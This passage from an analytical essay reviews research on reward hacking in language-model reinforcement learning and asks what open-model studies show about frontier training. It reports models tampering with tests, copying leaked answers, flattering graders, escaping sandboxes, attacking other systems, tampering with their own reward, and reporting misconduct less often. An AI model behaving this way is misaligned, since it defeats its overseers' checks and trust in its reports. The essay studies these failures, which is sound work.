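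Researchers may eventually be able to look for goals in a model's activations. *The Value Axis* (2026) describes a direction in the activations that reflects the model's estimate of how well it will do on its current task. The signal works across mathematics, coding and other domains, and influences whether the model continues with an approach or tries another. If the value were high just after a late checkpoint overwrote a test, but not after an earlier checkpoint did the same, that would suggest that the model's criterion for success had changed.

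Measuring the value a model assigns to its actions would avoid relying on invented documents or on the model's own account of itself. But *The Value Axis* leaves to future work whether misaligned training makes a model assign higher value to misaligned actions, and there are many reasonable ways to construct a value axis. A high value might also mean only that the model expects to pass, as a model with a few reliable tricks would. Researchers would need to compare tasks where cheating passes with tasks where the model knows that cheating fails.

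## Judging what open runs show about frontier training

Frontier laboratories keep their models' weights, the environments and much of the training recipe private, so outsiders can't repeat their training runs. Golechha and colleagues therefore rebuilt Anthropic's experiment with open models. The case for learning about frontier training from open runs has three premises, each with some support: the algorithms are related, the exploits resemble those in real training environments, and the behaviour recurs across model families. Together these premises make it likely that frontier models learn to cheat in broadly similar ways, but nobody can use them to predict a frontier model's hack rate or misalignment score.

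### Related algorithms in a different recipe

Developers still use GRPO, the algorithm in most open studies, to train very large models. The largest model described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has 1.6 trillion parameters, with 49 billion active for each token. DeepSeek fine-tuned specialist models for different domains, then trained them with GRPO using settings close to those of its earlier work. If a coding specialist's verifier has a loophole, a rollout that exploits it gains an advantage, as in the Countdown example.

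The objection concerns the next stage, in which the final V4 model learns from more than ten specialists through multi-teacher on-policy distillation, whereas R1 itself went through reinforcement learning. The final model (the student) generates its own rollouts, and training moves its token probabilities towards those of the relevant specialist (the teacher). Distillation replaced the stage in which DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train one model on mixed tasks.

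A cheat could reach the final model differently under this recipe. Xiaomi introduced the multi-teacher method in *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), where the distillation part of a token's advantage is

$$\hat A_t=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{student}}(y_t)}$$

Suppose that at some point in a coding task the teacher starts to overwrite the tests with probability 0.9 and continues honestly with probability 0.1, while the student's probabilities are 0.01 and 0.99. An honest token then has an advantage of about −2.3, and a cheating one about +4.5. Training therefore moves the student towards the cheat even if its rollouts contain only honest work and the task's verifier has no loophole. Distillation can thus pass on a cheat that never appears in a rollout, which GRPO can't reinforce. By default, Xiaomi also adds a reward-based advantage such as GRPO's, so a faulty verifier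 can still affect the student directly.

Distillation might also limit how far the effects of learning to cheat spread. Each teacher supervises only prompts from its own domain, so the student could copy test tampering from the coding teacher while a safety teacher that never learned to cheat guides its behaviour elsewhere. In that case, R1-style experiments would overstate the risk of broader misconduct. Distillation does transfer ability well. MiMo-V2-Flash's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 67.8% to 73.4% during distillation, close to its best teacher's 74.2%.

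Outside groups could test whether cheating transfers from teacher to student too. NVIDIA's *Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation (MOPD)* (2026) describes support for the method in the NeMo RL library, built on the library's GRPO trainer, and reports experiments with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model. Training was stable when teacher and student had the same origin but became unstable with outside teachers, and one run collapsed around step 18. A group could therefore start from one Qwen model, train a coding teacher on tasks with a loophole and a mathematics teacher on tasks without one, distill both into a student from the same model, and measure the student's hack rate on both kinds of task.

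In the Interconnects podcast episode *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Lambert and Timbers trace the method from MiMo-V2-Flash to DeepSeek-V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) adds Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2 as related cases. However, Kimi K2.5's developers don't mention the method, and Microsoft's recipe for MAI-Thinking-1 is closer to R1's. Microsoft trained three specialists with reinforcement learning, fine-tuned one model on their solutions, and then ran reinforcement learning again.

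R1-style training is therefore less representative of frontier training than it was in 2025, though not obsolete. Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, calls the model's simpler recipe "not representative" of frontier laboratories. So studies that chose Olmo for its public training data can show what reinforcement learning did to Olmo, but distilled models have to be tested separately.

### Realistic exploits in unrealistic proportions

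The loopholes in open studies resemble real ones. Gui lists editing or deleting tests, writing special cases for test inputs, and exiting early with a success code as known ways to hack coding environments. Researchers have planted loopholes that allow each of these. Leaked answers, such as fixes left in git history, are also common.

Models find such leaks without help. *One to More, More to One* (2026) reports another case, found in an audit of unrestricted pilot runs. In the CodeWorld environment of an early *Maco-RL* run, the model copied leaked reference code in 12.33% of all rollouts and 42.84% of rewarded rollouts.

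However, a model encounters planted exploits more often than accidental ones. Every task in Wong's environment rewards the same trick, whereas a production run also includes many tasks whose verifiers reward only honest work. An open run with a loophole in every task could therefore exaggerate how quickly cheating becomes dominant.

Planted exploits can also lead researchers to underestimate the problem, because they cover only what the designers thought of. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that Xiaomi's screening before training revealed many exploits that the company had not seen in earlier runs and that its usual cleaning had missed. Xiaomi had also turned examples of earlier hacking into training data meant to discourage it, so the cheating rates in MiMo-V2.6 don't show what a model trained without that data would have done.

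### Behaviour that recurs across families

Models from the Qwen, Llama, Phi, Olmo, gpt-oss and Kimi families have all learned to hack in at least one study. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) took versions of gpt-oss-20b with and without training to have a particular character, and trained them on some of Yudelson and Ivanov's environments. The versions with character training still learned to hack.

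Open runs give weaker evidence that models will discover exploits than that they will use them. Hu and colleagues' prompts ranged from a request to hack to a statement that only dangerously misaligned AIs would do so. Even the neutral prompt described the exploits, as behaviours that other models had shown during training. Such runs can show that several model families will use a known exploit, but not that they would find it themselves. Without such help, only two of Khalifa and colleagues' eight models learned to cheat. How far cheating spreads to other misconduct varies even more between models.

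Model families are also less independent than they appear. Timbers suspects that Chinese laboratories train on the outputs of leading closed models and of their own specialist models. A few cheats copied from another model can be enough to start reward hacking later, so two families could share a habit because they trained on outputs from the same model.

A model that was not trained on another model's outputs would provide better evidence. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a model trained without distillation from other companies' models, with no synthetic text in pretraining and no reasoning traces before reinforcement learning. If this model learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, imitation would be a less likely explanation.

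### How large the gap is

The table compares Wong's small runs with three larger projects whose developers have published figures. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes Avalon-M1-Mini, from the company General Reasoning. Microsoft's number of environments comes from Microsoft AI's *MAI Thinking 1 Model Card*. Microsoft's task length and daily rollouts come from a chart in Lambert's November lecture. The chart covers one day of a production run and may be about a different model.

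| | Wong's Qwen3-4B | Avalon-M1-Mini | MiMo-V2-Flash | Microsoft AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (active) | 4 billion | 120 billion (12 billion) | 309 billion (15 billion) | About 1 trillion (35 billion) |
| Tasks or environments | 992 problems | 147 environments | About 320,000 agent tasks | More than 8 million environments |
| One attempt | One answer of up to 1,536 tokens | Up to nine agents, in some cases for over five hours | Many turns with tools | Median of 93 minutes and 249 turns in software engineering |
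| Amount of training | 200 steps, 51,200 rollouts | At least 200 steps | About 120,000 environments in the coding run | Thousands of steps; 1 million rollouts charted for one day |

The environment counts aren't directly comparable, because Zarov and colleagues count a whole collection of tasks as one environment, while Xiaomi, and presumably Microsoft, count individual tasks.

Model size is the easiest part of frontier training for open runs to match, and computing power is harder. Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5, which has about as many parameters as MAI-Thinking-1. But DeepSeek used about 101,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero, more than 8,000 times as many as one of Wong's runs, and developers have since greatly expanded reinforcement learning.

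More rollouts give rare behaviour more chances to appear. An exploit that a model tries once in a million rollouts would appear about once in the day that Microsoft charted, but in only about one in 20 of Wong's full runs. If an exploit never appears in a small study, that is therefore weak evidence that a large run won't reinforce it.

Task length also affects what open runs can show about frontier training. Half of Microsoft's software engineering rollouts last longer than 93 minutes, about 100 times as long as one of Wong's whole training steps. An agent with hundreds of turns can explore its surroundings and prepare a cheat in stages. When Zarov and colleagues trained groups of agents, the agents kept refusing to take harmful actions, but in two of three scenarios they became less likely to report misconduct to people outside the group. No study of single answers could have revealed this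 change. Zarov and colleagues suspect that the agents reported less because training never rewarded such reports, but they didn't isolate the cause.

Lambert argues that complete frontier post-training is quickly becoming less accessible, as pretraining had by early 2023. He thinks funding and commitment could solve the problem. He has an interest in that conclusion because he runs a new post-training nonprofit, but the figures support his diagnosis. Organisation is also an obstacle. In the podcast, he recalls that Olmo 3's post-training pushed the limits of what Ai2 could organise, while large companies can assign separate teams to separate specialists.

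His argument concerns complete post-training, so it doesn't rule out cheap experiments on a single mechanism. Extrapolating from them is harder. In *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models*, Lambert (2026) lists scaling laws for reinforcement learning and open environments among the field's most neglected questions. Predicting how hacking changes with more computing power and more varied tasks would require both.

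### What developers have seen in their own runs

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described reward hacking in the company's own training. In February, Anthropic had discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview and resumed from an earlier checkpoint, for two reasons:

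- The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even when the task mentioned no reviewer. It had learned this in environments whose prompts did include one.
- The model kept adding disclaimers and caveats to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty.

Anthropic then changed the environments to stop the model from learning these habits again. Neither habit resembles the test tampering in most open studies. The closest open counterpart is probably CHERRL, in which Wang and colleagues' models learned to praise themselves because a grader rewarded it. Studies that use only unit tests would miss this kind of hacking, in which the model writes to please whoever judges it.

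By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month and rebuilt its system. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix, but that figure includes broken tasks and configuration mistakes as well as environments that models could hack. Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer.

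The company then ran an experiment that outsiders can't repeat. It trained an Opus-class Claude model on 80 of its real environments that models had hacked or that reviewers had found hackable. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward function. The starting model and several released models did not misbehave as much.

This experiment is better evidence about frontier training than any open run, because the environments, exploits and model all came from a frontier laboratory. But Anthropic deliberately selected flawed environments, so the experiment shows what concentrated hacking can do rather than what happens in a normal run. A control trained on repaired versions of the same 80 environments would strengthen the evidence.

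Among other developers, Xiaomi published examples of its models' reasoning and actions, and *Maco-RL* includes hacking rates for one run. Fortune (2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic partly blamed their reinforcement learning environments for their models' recent misconduct. OpenAI has added monitoring that should alert its staff within 30 minutes and pause the activity if they can't resolve the alert in that time. According to Lambert, the company estimated that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

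These accounts support the view that reward hacking occurs in large production runs. They are less useful for measuring it, since companies choose what to publish and Anthropic's post gives no hack rates by training step. Full access to a run doesn't guarantee a correct diagnosis. In its September assessment of the incidents, Anthropic could not identify a single root cause, and acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment this severe.

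### What small models can and can't show

Prime Intellect argues that small models are the right place to study reward hacking. Researchers usually learn about a hack after a large run and then work backwards to the fault in the reward. Runs with a 1-billion-parameter model are small enough that researchers can try dozens of variations in a day. A program can also detect Prime Intellect's hidden words with certainty, so researchers can measure how a hidden reward competes with the visible task without relying on a judge that may make errors.

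The simplicity of hidden-word experiments also limits their results, because a model can produce the word without understanding that it is exploiting anything. A capable agent can read the grading code, infer what it checks and combine several weaknesses. Hidden-word experiments could not predict an escape like the one Anthropic describes, in which OpenAI's models got out of a sealed sandbox through a previously unknown vulnerability.

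Small models are well suited to studying how training amplifies a behaviour once it has appeared, such as whether larger groups of rollouts or harder tasks speed up hacking, because the GRPO arithmetic behind those effects doesn't depend on model size. Small models provide little evidence about which exploits a capable model will find, or whether it will reason about its grader.

Even results about amplification need checking at several model sizes, because giving a model permission to optimise for hidden patterns had different outcomes in Prime Intellect's own 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter models. A sensible approach is to use small models to narrow down explanations, then repeat the most important comparison on a large one.

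### A checklist for judging a claim

These questions apply to developers' reports as well as to open studies:

- **Did the researchers tell the model about the exploit?** If a prompt, an invented document or a fine-tuning example revealed it, the study is about using a known exploit, not discovering one.
- **Did they run a control on the same tasks with the loophole closed?** A comparison with the starting model alone isn't enough.
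- **How many seeds did they use?** Three can be too few, as Wong's tests of monitors showed. *It's Just a Small Weapon* shows each repeated training run as well as the average, which lets readers see how much the runs differ.
- **How many model families did they test, and how did those models learn?** Two families that copied the same teacher count for less than two with separate histories. A result from an R1-style run also needs repeating before anyone applies it to a model distilled from several teachers.
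- **Can outsiders examine the checkpoints and rollouts?** Only OpenAI can grant access to the o3 checkpoints that Højmark and colleagues compared. Without the rollouts, readers also can't check whether the detector mistook bugs or misunderstandings for hacks.
- **Did they report the runs that failed?** EleutherAI described its unsuccessful attempts to make Qwen hack, which helped to show how much the choice of exploits matters. If a paper reports only successful runs, readers can't tell whether hacking appeared in three attempts out of three or three out of thirty.
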